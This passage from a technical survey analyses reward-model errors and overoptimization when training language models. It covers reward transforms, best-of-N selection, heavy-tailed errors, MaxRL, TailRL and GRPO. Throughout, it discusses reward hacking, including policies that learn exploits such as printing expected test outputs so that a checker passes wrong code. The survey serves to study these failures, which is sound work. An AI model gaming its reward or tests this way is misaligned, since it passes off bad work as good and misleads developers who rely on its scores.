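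Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simplified case of this kind. The untrained model almost always gives a good response, but with a small probability ε it gives one of several bad ones, which are truly worth one point less but score γ points higher with the judge. If ε is 0.001 and γ is one point, a sample of 100 ordinary responses would contain no bad one about 90% of the time, so the judge would look well calibrated. Yet training on the raw score with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained policy gives bad responses 96% of the time.

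A log-sigmoid can change this result a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the scores lie relative to the reference. Suppose the judge scores the bad responses one point above the good one. If the good response scores at the reference, bad responses end up as 4% of the trained policy's output. If it scores four points below the reference, they end up as 94%. A log-sigmoid therefore offers little protection on prompts where every response the model can give scores well below the reference.

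Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound on the damage. They measure a policy by the true reward minus the KL penalty. The loss from training on an imperfect score is at most

(1/2β) · C · (variance of the error)

The variance is taken over the responses a developer uses to check the reward model. C measures how well those responses cover the ones that training could make common. Formally, it is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any policy on the path from the trained policy to the ideal one and its probability in the checking sample. In the example above, the variance is only about 0.004, but C is very large. The bound holds for any reward, so it also applies to a transformed score, provided the true objective is on the same transformed scale.

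Well-behaved errors have a milder effect. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) proves that when the true and approximate rewards are jointly normal, the error's variance as a fraction of the true reward's variance determines how far the trained policy is from the ideal one. If that fraction is one quarter, the trained policy is a quarter as far from the ideal policy, in KL divergence, as the untrained model was.

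### Why equal β is not a fair comparison

The comparisons so far hold β fixed, which favours flat transforms. For normally distributed rewards, the divergence of the optimal policy from its starting point is the variance of the reward divided by 2β². A transform that halves the standard deviation of the rewards therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter. More generally, *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that each increase in 1/β adds divergence in proportion to the variance of the reward under the current policy. Once a policy's rewards reach the flat part of a log-sigmoid, that variance is small, so lowering β changes the policy only slowly.

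In practice, Wang and colleagues needed smaller penalties with the log-sigmoid than with the raw reward to reach the same divergences. For helpfulness, their settings correspond to β from 0.088 to 0.285 for the raw reward and from 0.020 to 0.140 for the log-sigmoid.

For example, suppose the untrained model's scores for a prompt are normal with standard deviation 1, and the reference is their 85th percentile, so the average centred score is about −1. With β = 0.5, training on the raw score gives a divergence of 2.0 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence), while training on the log-sigmoid gives 0.54. Lowering β to about 0.16 raises the log-sigmoid's divergence to 2.0 nats. The table gives the noise pull for s = 0.1.

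| Centred score | Raw, β = 0.5 (KL 2.0) | Log-sigmoid, β = 0.5 (KL 0.54) | Log-sigmoid, β = 0.16 (KL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| −1 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.001 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.010 | −0.005 | −0.004 |

The log-sigmoid is never worse at equal β, but at equal divergence it is worse for every response that scores less than about 0.4 above the reference, and three times worse for the lowest-scoring responses. About 92% of the untrained model's responses fall below that threshold, compared with about a fifth of the trained policy's. The extra pull is therefore strongest early in training and on prompts that the policy never learns to answer well. If the smallest values of β that Wang and colleagues used for each reward reach similar divergences, the same calculation raises the threshold from about 0.4 to about 1.1 points above the reference.

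Whether a concave transform increases the effect of noise on the policy depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Divergence is the better quantity to fix, because it limits how much true reward any policy can gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no policy within a divergence K of a starting policy that ignores rewards can gain more than σ√(2K), whatever reward it trains on. They also prove a limit set by the preference data, and conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. A larger K risks overoptimization.

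Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different algorithms at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement. A policy can also diverge in ways that affect neither the score nor the true reward. A fair test of a transform therefore keeps the algorithm the same and changes only the reward.

### What a curve can gain at equal divergence

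A larger pull at low scores and a smaller one at high scores could balance out, and in one important case they nearly do. Let m(x) be the average true reward of the untrained model's responses with score x. The optimal policy weights responses by their score alone, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of responses at each score. For every transform, the policy's true reward is therefore the average of m over the scores it obtains.

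If true rewards and errors are both normal, independent and of constant variance, m is a straight line. Gao and colleagues give its slope as the true reward's share of the score's variance. If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, each extra point of score adds 0.8 points of true reward on average, regardless of which transform was used in training. Two policies with the same average score therefore have the same average true reward. The KL-penalised optimum for the raw score has the highest average score possible at its divergence, so no transform can achieve a higher average true reward at the same divergence. In the worked example, the raw score gains 2.00 points and the log-sigmoid gains 1.94, about 3% less.

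A curved transform can therefore increase the true reward at a given divergence only if m is also curved. If the reward model separates mediocre answers from good ones but cannot separate good from excellent, m flattens at the top and a concave transform helps. The best transform at any divergence is m, for the same reason that the raw score is best when m is straight. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) finds that, for reward-guided sampling with weak optimization, the divergence between the ideal policy and one trained on a function of imperfect rewards is that function's mean squared error divided by 2β². This also favors m, which has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the score.

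Large errors on bad responses lift some of them to high scores, where they pull m down, and this favours a transform that flattens at the top. If the only effect of these errors were to make low scores less informative than high ones, m would be flat at the bottom, and a transform that is steep there would be the wrong shape. If m falls at very high scores, as overoptimization suggests, no increasing transform can follow it. Such a transform can at most flatten, so that higher scores earn no extra reward.

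The argument assumes the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real language model learns general behaviors, and a behavior that raises scores on one prompt may spread to others where it does harm.

### Speed of learning

Few training runs reach the optimum, so a transform's effect on training speed also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* relates this speed to reward variance, which is how much the reward varies between the responses a policy is likely to give to one prompt. When this variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small for a while. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. This bound applies to both the score and the true reward.

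Near z = 4, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.018, so the variance of the transformed reward is about 3,000 times smaller than that of the raw score. If a policy's responses to all its training prompts clustered there, the minimum time would be about 15 times as long as with the raw score.

One experiment in the paper isolates this effect from reward error. The researchers used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters separately against this reward, five learned reward models, and a copy of the true reward compressed without changing any ranking. On a common scale, the compressed copy had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the true reward and 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. The learned models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The compressed copy ranked every pair correctly, yet it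 raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

With longer training, the learned reward models' advantage faded. The true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on them than when it was trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell as the policy hacked the learned reward. High reward variance speeds up optimization of the reward used in training, whether that raises or lowers the true reward.

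A flat transform therefore slows both hacking and improvement. If a developer stops a raw run and a log-sigmoid run after the same number of steps, the log-sigmoid run may show less hacking only because its policy has changed less. This is another reason to compare the runs at equal divergence.

Some algorithms undo part of the flattening. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now widely used to train models to reason, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Because of the division, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.02 also leaves the update unchanged. In a group of two responses at z = 3.5 and z = 4.5, the rewards differ by only 0.019 under the log-sigmoid, but after the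 division they produce the same update as the raw scores would.

GRPO preserves the relative spacing of rewards among three or more responses. For scores of 3, 4 and 5, the log-sigmoid makes the lower gap 2.7 times as large as the upper one, both before and after GRPO's normalization. But the log-sigmoid no longer reduces the influence of prompts that the policy already answers well. Those prompts can even add noise, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges any randomness that the transform did not shrink. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

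Developers often omit the KL penalty. Ge and colleagues leave it out for tasks with checkable answers, citing evidence that training is faster and works better without it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy under any increasing transform is to always give the highest-scoring response. The transform's shape then affects only the path and speed of training, and how much error the policy learns depends on when the developer stops.

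## Theorems and simulations: selecting the highest score when errors vary

Best-of-N is the simplest setting for studying overoptimization because the model stays fixed and the developer chooses only how many responses to draw. The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

Applying an increasing transform to a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, because the ranking of responses stays the same. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that such a transform also has no effect on training a policy to imitate best-of-N, because the training objective uses only the rank of each score among the starting model's responses.

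A transform can again change which response wins when a developer adds rewards together. Suppose response A scores 0 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, relative to the reference, and response B scores 3 and −2. The raw totals are 0 and 1, so B wins. If the developer applies the log-sigmoid to each score before adding, the totals are −1.39 and −2.18, so A wins. But if the reward model overrates B's harmlessness by one point, B's total rises to −1.36 and B wins. Overrating B's helpfulness by one point would add only 0.03 to its total.

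A transform also matters when a policy is trained on the reward with gradient updates, but its effect shrinks as the KL penalty coefficient β decreases. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for any two transforms in a family of smooth transforms, the divergence between their optimal policies falls in proportion to β.

### Selection on noise

Suppose the score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that responses with score s have an average true reward of

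E[X] + (s − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is again the true reward's share of the score's variance. In the table below, the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| N | Winner's score, error SD 0.5 | Winner's true reward | Winner's score, error SD 1 | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

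In best-of-N selection, the gap between the winner's score and its true reward grows with N. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the gap and an example in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

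However large the gap becomes, the true reward in the table keeps rising, because the fraction in the formula is always positive.

Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 responses and a sentence about a tornado from 100. (Single questions are erratic, and the clear decline appears only in averages over many.)

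Other measurements depart from the formula. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and the scores were not quite normal, particularly in the tails. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the gold model. If the formula held, a proxy's accuracy on pairs of responses would determine how much selection raises the true reward. An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a fraction of 0.8, and 75% to 0.5. In the experiment, proxies of similar accuracy gave very different results. With one gold model the true reward hardly fell under heavy selection, and with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

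### Heavy-tailed errors

True reward can fall if very large errors are too common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential of −x. They prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

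The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. For example, suppose scores follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. Giving 1% probability to scores above 100 raises the average by 1.5 points, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. Giving 0.01% probability to scores above 10,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.002 nats.

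If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a small change to the policy can barely affect the average true reward. A policy can therefore have an enormous score, a negligible KL penalty and no more true reward than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They point out that other kinds of policy also score highly, and training may not find this kind.

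Kwa and colleagues also analyse a rule that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, which is closer to best-of-N. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to its starting value if the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with the true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true reward, which they say seems not to hold in practice.

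This result depends heavily on the errors being independent of the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Even so, a very high threshold selects responses with middling true reward, because only they have errors large enough to reach it.

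Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that would get extreme scores from the larger model. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of about 13 nats, so it would be nothing like the policy constructed in the theorem. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although two older reward models are a small sample and a stronger search might find text with more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues think the decline seen by Gao and colleagues more likely came from errors that depend on the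 true reward.

### What a ceiling on the reward changes

A transform that is bounded above removes the heavy upper tail. The log-sigmoid is −0.69 at the reference and never exceeds 0. If a policy's responses all score at the reference, moving 1% of its output to responses with errors of any size raises its average reward by at most 0.007. The theorem's construction no longer works, because scores cannot rise enough to make up for how rare the responses are.

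The logarithm has no upper bound and protects less. Suppose scores are positive and the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. The logarithms of these scores have an exponential tail, which is light by the definition of Kwa and colleagues. But the optimal policy for the log score weights each response by its raw score to the power 1/β. If β is 1/3 or less, the average weight is infinite, so the largest errors still dominate. When the policy is optimized for the raw score instead, the average weight is infinite at every β.

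Kwa and colleagues note that if the ceiling applies to the policy's average reward instead of to each response's reward, the policy can get nearly all the available reward from rare extreme responses with almost no divergence. They also warn against a ceiling when the true reward has heavy tails. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

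A ceiling on the reward also does not correct the ranking of responses. Suppose a good response scores 6 points above the reference and a bad one scores 10 points above it because of an error. With β = 0.1, the raw reward multiplies the bad response's probability relative to the good one's by about 10¹⁷, while the log-sigmoid raises it by only 2%. The log-sigmoid nearly removes the incentive to prefer the bad response, but it gives no incentive to prefer the good one. If errors decide which responses reach the flat part of the curve, the policy learns to produce whatever mix of good and bad responses ends up there.

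The tail can also be estimated from bounded scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes a selection method for rewards between 0 and 1 that estimates the tail from the gaps between the top scores and 1.

### Three kinds of independent error

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when best-of-N improves, levels off or declines. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the scores for a prompt, so that Q(0.99) describes responses at the 99th percentile. The expected true reward of the winner is then

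V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile. With N = 64, half of all winners come from about the top 1% of scores.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N), the expected true reward from best-of-N, cannot change direction more often than Q, the expected true reward at each score quantile. If Q rises throughout, more draws always increase V(N). If Q rises and then falls, V(N) either has a single peak or declines from the start. The effect of adding one draw to N depends mainly on the slope of Q near quantile N/(N+1), so the quantile where Q starts to fall determines the N at which more draws start to lower V(N).

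For a true reward with an upper limit and an independent error, the shape of the error's upper tail decides what happens at the highest scores:

- With normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum, though very slowly.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the starting average and the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, it returns to the starting average, so best-of-N with a huge N is no better than a random choice.

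An extreme score can come from a high true reward with a large error or from a lower true reward with an even larger error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the even larger error is far less likely, so the score is strong evidence of quality. If they follow a Laplace distribution, each extra point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor however large the error already is, so the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise. For example, if half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer earns one point and the Laplace error has scale 1, the top-scoring answers are correct 73% of the time however many answers the developer draws. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, one extra point hardly changes the likelihood of an already enormous error, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

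As the number of draws N grows, even a rare heavy-tailed component of the error eventually determines which draw scores highest, but a test with few draws will not reveal this. If a flaw affects only the top one in 10,000 scores, it changes the winner's average true reward at N = 100 by at most 1% of the reward's range. So even if average true reward rises up to one value of N, it may still fall over the next thousand draws.

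### Errors that are largest on bad responses

Normal errors are safe in this analysis only if their variance is the same for good and bad responses. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of the error depends on the true reward and is largest at one level. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the true reward of the highest-scoring response converges to that level. If that level is below the average true reward, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking a response at random.

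The log-likelihood of a score s from a response with true reward r contains the term −s²/2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The terms that contain r grow at most in proportion to s. For a large enough score, a difference in σ therefore affects the log-likelihood more than any difference in r.

Take a model whose responses are half good and half bad. Good responses have a true reward of 1 and an error with standard deviation 0.5. Bad ones have a true reward of −1 and an error with standard deviation 1.5. The reward model ranks a random good response above a random bad one 90% of the time. But while 85% of the responses that score above 1 are good, only half of those above 2 are, and fewer than 1% of those above 3. Best-of-N therefore helps at first and then fails almost completely:

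| N | Winner is good | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 64 | 49% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −0.96 |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same result for right and wrong answers by comparing the highest score in each group. With few draws, the group with the higher average score usually wins. With many draws, the group with the larger variance does. They estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at about

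N = exp( (difference in average score)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviation)²) )

In the example, the averages differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 1, so the formula gives N = 7, close to the actual peak. If the standard deviations differed by 0.5, it would give about 3,000, and if they differed by 0.25, about 10¹⁴. A modest difference in noise may therefore not matter at any number of draws a developer could make in practice.

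### Simulated and real candidate pools

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses, and they counted a decline only if it was statistically clear. With a uniform true reward, the setting that matches their assumptions, best-of-N declined in 24 of 54 combinations, which were all those with the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error. Normal errors never caused a decline. A better reward model made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the drop that followed from 0.50 to 0.30.

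Another 12 simulations used normal errors whose standard deviation varied with the true reward, by a factor of about seven between the worst responses and the best. In the six where the best responses had the noisiest scores, the true reward was highest at N = 512. In the six where the worst responses had the noisiest scores, the true reward peaked and then declined in four, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest drop was 1.939 on a scale where the average response has a true reward of 0 and the best possible response 1.73, so best-of-N had become much worse than random choice. One of the reward models in these four simulations ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. In the other two of these six simulations, where the score correlated most strongly with the true reward, the theory predicts a decline beyond N = 512.

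Noise that grew towards both extremes of true reward caused no decline, because errors were then as large for very good responses as for very bad ones. Whether a decline occurs depends on whether bad responses have a larger share of the highest scores.

Failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues took 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks with checkable answers and scored them with 13 reward models. In 6 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on a code-writing task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. Selecting with one of these reward models improved correctness up to N = 2, then lowered it by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others clearly reduced correctness from the second draw on, the worst by 17 points. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more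 likely to parse without errors and include documentation.

Unlike the simulated failures, these would also have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test, because the six reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on the code task. Accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a measure based on the top scores did. The real data therefore contain no clear case of a generally accurate reward model that fails because its errors are largest on bad responses. But 32 draws is a small sample, and Yano and colleagues report that wrong answers often have more variable scores than correct ones.

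The failures also depended on which language model wrote the responses. The reward model that peaked at N = 2 was good at picking out correct programs among Llama 3 8B's responses, but picked out wrong ones among Claude 3 Haiku's. A reward model could therefore become unreliable during reinforcement learning, since the policy's responses change throughout training.

A transform cannot change which response scores highest, so the direct remedy is to draw fewer responses. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on N and tested it on the other half. Compared with N = 32, the limit raised correctness by 9 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. Choosing the limit required answers already marked right or wrong. The spread of the top scores alone did not predict failures.

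### The same errors in a trained policy

Now suppose that the developer trains a policy on the example of good and bad responses, with the reference at a score of 0. At equal divergence, the optimal policies compare as follows:

| Divergence | Good responses, raw score | Good responses, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 nats | 68% (β = 0.67) | 77% (β = 0.1) |
| 6.6 nats | 18% (β = 0.39) | 1% (β = 0.01) |

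At the smaller divergence, the log-sigmoid helps because it adds little reward for very high scores, which mostly belong to bad responses. To move the policy much further with such a flat reward, the developer has to make β so small that the policy mostly produces responses scoring above about 3, nearly all of which are bad. Using the raw score also leads to mostly bad responses but keeps some good ones with moderate scores. Noisy scores on low-quality responses are therefore dangerous with or without a transform, and at a high enough divergence the log-sigmoid makes the damage worse.

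## Curved functions of an estimated average: success rates and returns

The transforms so far act on each response's score, so the policy maximises the average of g(r). A developer can instead average the rewards first and then apply the curve, so the policy maximises g(average of r). If the average is large enough, repeat noise cancels before the curve can turn it into a Jensen bias, but fixed errors remain.

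For binary rewards, only the average can be curved. Many maths and programming tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A straight line passes through any two points, so every transform of such a reward is linear:

g(r) = g(0) + (g(1) − g(0)) · r

Transforming a binary reward therefore only shifts and rescales it, which has the same effect as changing β. Curvature can matter only when the function is applied to the prompt's success rate p, the probability that the policy's answer is correct. The worked examples below are original calculations unless a source is cited.

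### Training on the logarithm of the success rate

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over prompts. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of log p instead, and call their method MaxRL. Supervised training of a classifier already works this way, because it maximises the log-probability of the correct label. The gradient is

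gradient of log p = (1/p) · gradient of p

Raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 is then worth as much as raising one from 0.5 to 1. The weight 1/p is hard to estimate when successes are rare, so Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. One minus this probability is known as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the pass@1 term. Keeping T terms gives the weight

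(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p

which equals 1 for T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

To estimate this gradient, MaxRL samples N answers to a prompt, of which K are correct. For each correct answer it computes the change in the policy's parameters that would make the answer more likely. REINFORCE adds up these changes and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K and makes no update if K is zero. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average MaxRL update is exactly the gradient of the objective with N terms. Extra samples therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise. With 16 samples, the weight at p = 0.01 is about 15, well short of 100. (The version they use in practice subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no correct answer, which makes it unbiased for N − 1 terms.)

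On a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per prompt beat RLOO with 128. RLOO is a similar method without the 1/K weighting. On two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 maths problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. But when a smaller model was trained repeatedly on one fixed set of school maths problems, the other methods peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

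A program can check the answers to all these tasks, so the experiments do not test what MaxRL does with an unreliable reward.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The logarithm is steepest at low success rates, where a few false successes can outnumber the real ones. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. The observed success rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, and about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the false positives are random, a small rise in the true success rate raises the observed rate by 0.95 times as much. The logarithm then gives that rise a weight of 0.95/0.0595, or about 16, instead of the 1/0.01 = 100 it would have with a perfect checker.

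| True success rate | Observed rate | Weight, perfect checker | Weight, 5% false positives | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 10 | 6.6 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 0.0595 | 100 | 16 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 1,000 | 19 | 98% |

With a perfect checker the weight has no upper limit, but with 5% false positives it never exceeds 0.95/0.05 = 19. The errors make the logarithmic curve closer to a straight line near zero. In practice, a small sample already limits the weight, so the false positives lower it by less. With 16 samples, they reduce the weight at p = 0.01 from about 15 to about 10.

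Random false negatives do less harm. If the checker rejects a fraction b of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the observed success rate is (1 − b) · p. Its logarithm is log p plus a constant, so the gradient is unchanged. This holds even if the checker is stricter on some prompts than on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the strictly checked prompts less weight. However, the policy has fewer successes to learn from.

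The effect of false positives on a policy depends on whether the policy can learn to produce them. If the checker accepts wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer earns more reward on average than another. The effects of the accepted wrong answers on the parameters then largely cancel, so the average update still points towards correct answers, even though most accepted answers are wrong. But the false positives add noise. At p = 0.01, a developer needs about six times as many samples to measure the gradient of p as precisely as without them, assuming that right and wrong answers have similar-sized effects on the parameters.

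MaxRL amplifies this noise on very hard prompts. If the policy cannot solve a prompt at all, a perfect checker never triggers an update. But if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, 56% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one accepted answer. A single accepted answer has weight 1/16 under REINFORCE and weight 1 under MaxRL. The resulting updates average to zero, but each one moves the policy in an arbitrary direction.

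Now suppose the same wrong answers all exploit one flaw in the checker, for example by printing the expected test outputs without computing them. The checker accepts this exploit every time, and the untrained policy uses it in 4.95% of its answers. The observed success rate is again 0.0595, but the policy can raise it by using the exploit more often. If training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until the observed success rate is 100%, 17% of the policy's answers are correct and 83% are exploits. A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct the rewards, but here the false-positive rate rises as the policy learns.

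On a single prompt, the logarithm changes only the size of the update, not the balance between correct answers and exploits. Across prompts, it shifts weight towards those where most accepted answers are wrong. For example, suppose two prompts have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and 5% of wrong answers are accepted on each. Wrong answers then get 13% of the weight on accepted answers under ordinary reinforcement learning, 44% under training on the logarithm, and 35% under MaxRL with 16 samples per prompt. An exploit that works on many prompts would therefore spread faster than under ordinary reinforcement learning. The logarithm fits the hypothesis better than the log-sigmoid does, because it is steepest where errors are largest relative to real successes.

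An intermediate weight would reduce this effect. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective. For a group of 16 answers with one success, the estimator multiplies the correct answer's update by 0.06 at γ = 0, 0.28 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 8.5 at γ = 2. Before truncation, wrong answers in the two-prompt example get about a quarter of the weight at γ = 0.5 and three quarters at γ = 2.

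Zheng also argues that the logarithm is not always the best choice, even with a perfect checker. Larger values of γ give more weight to groups with few successes, which makes updates noisier. Zheng compares values of γ at the same update length, since a larger γ could otherwise look better because it produces bigger steps. The best value then depends on how the developer measures success, how easily training can change each prompt's success rate, and how noisy the estimator is. False positives would be another reason to choose a smaller γ.

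### Success at every threshold

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL, which needs a binary reward, to rewards between 0 and 1. The method, TailRL, treats every threshold τ as a separate test that a response passes if its reward exceeds τ. If p(τ) is the probability of passing, the ordinary expected reward is the average of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL instead maximises the average of log p(τ). For a binary reward, all the tests are the same, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

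At each threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the sampled responses that pass. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. All three pass the thresholds below 0.2, two pass those between 0.2 and 0.4, and only the best passes those between 0.4 and 0.9. Their credits are 0.07, 0.17 and 0.67. REINFORCE, which divides each reward by the number of responses, would give 0.07, 0.13 and 0.30.

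This logarithm is a concave function of a probability, but it gives extra weight to high rewards, whereas a concave transform of the score gives them less weight. TailRL counts the best response's lead over the second-best in full, while REINFORCE divides it by the number of responses. If a reward model's error lifts one of 16 responses above all the others, the part of the error that puts it ahead of the second-best counts 16 times as much under TailRL as under REINFORCE, which makes the winner's curse more harmful.

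Ramasubramanian and colleagues show that the extra weight can raise the average reward when the reward is accurate. They trained a model to speed up C++ programs, with a reward equal to the speedup for correct programs and zero for incorrect ones. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. The researchers measured running times in a simulator to prevent timing noise from creating false speedups, which TailRL would have favoured.

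Transforming the score can offset some of this emphasis. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that weighting thresholds unequally is equivalent to applying an increasing transform to the reward before using TailRL. A transform that flattens at the top therefore gives less weight to the thresholds that only the highest scores pass. Their experiments weight all thresholds equally.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

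GRPO also reweights prompts, although its designers introduced the division by the standard deviation as a way of normalising rewards. For a binary reward the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so Tajwar and colleagues give GRPO's weight as

1 / √(p(1 − p))

The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so GRPO emphasises hard prompts less than the logarithm does, but it also emphasises very easy ones. In the two-prompt example, 20% of the weight GRPO puts on accepted answers goes to wrong ones, compared with 13% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 44% for the logarithm. On very easy prompts, false negatives become the problem. If the policy is right 99% of the time and the checker rejects 5% of correct answers, 83% of the rejected answers are correct.

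For continuous rewards, the observed variance includes the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as true quality plus noise and point out that GRPO gives every prompt the same total variance when it divides by the standard deviation. It therefore amplifies the noise on prompts where the policy's responses are all about equally good. The table compares two prompts with the same noise standard deviation, 0.3, but different spreads in true quality.

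| Spread of true rewards | Observed spread | True spread after division | Noise after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

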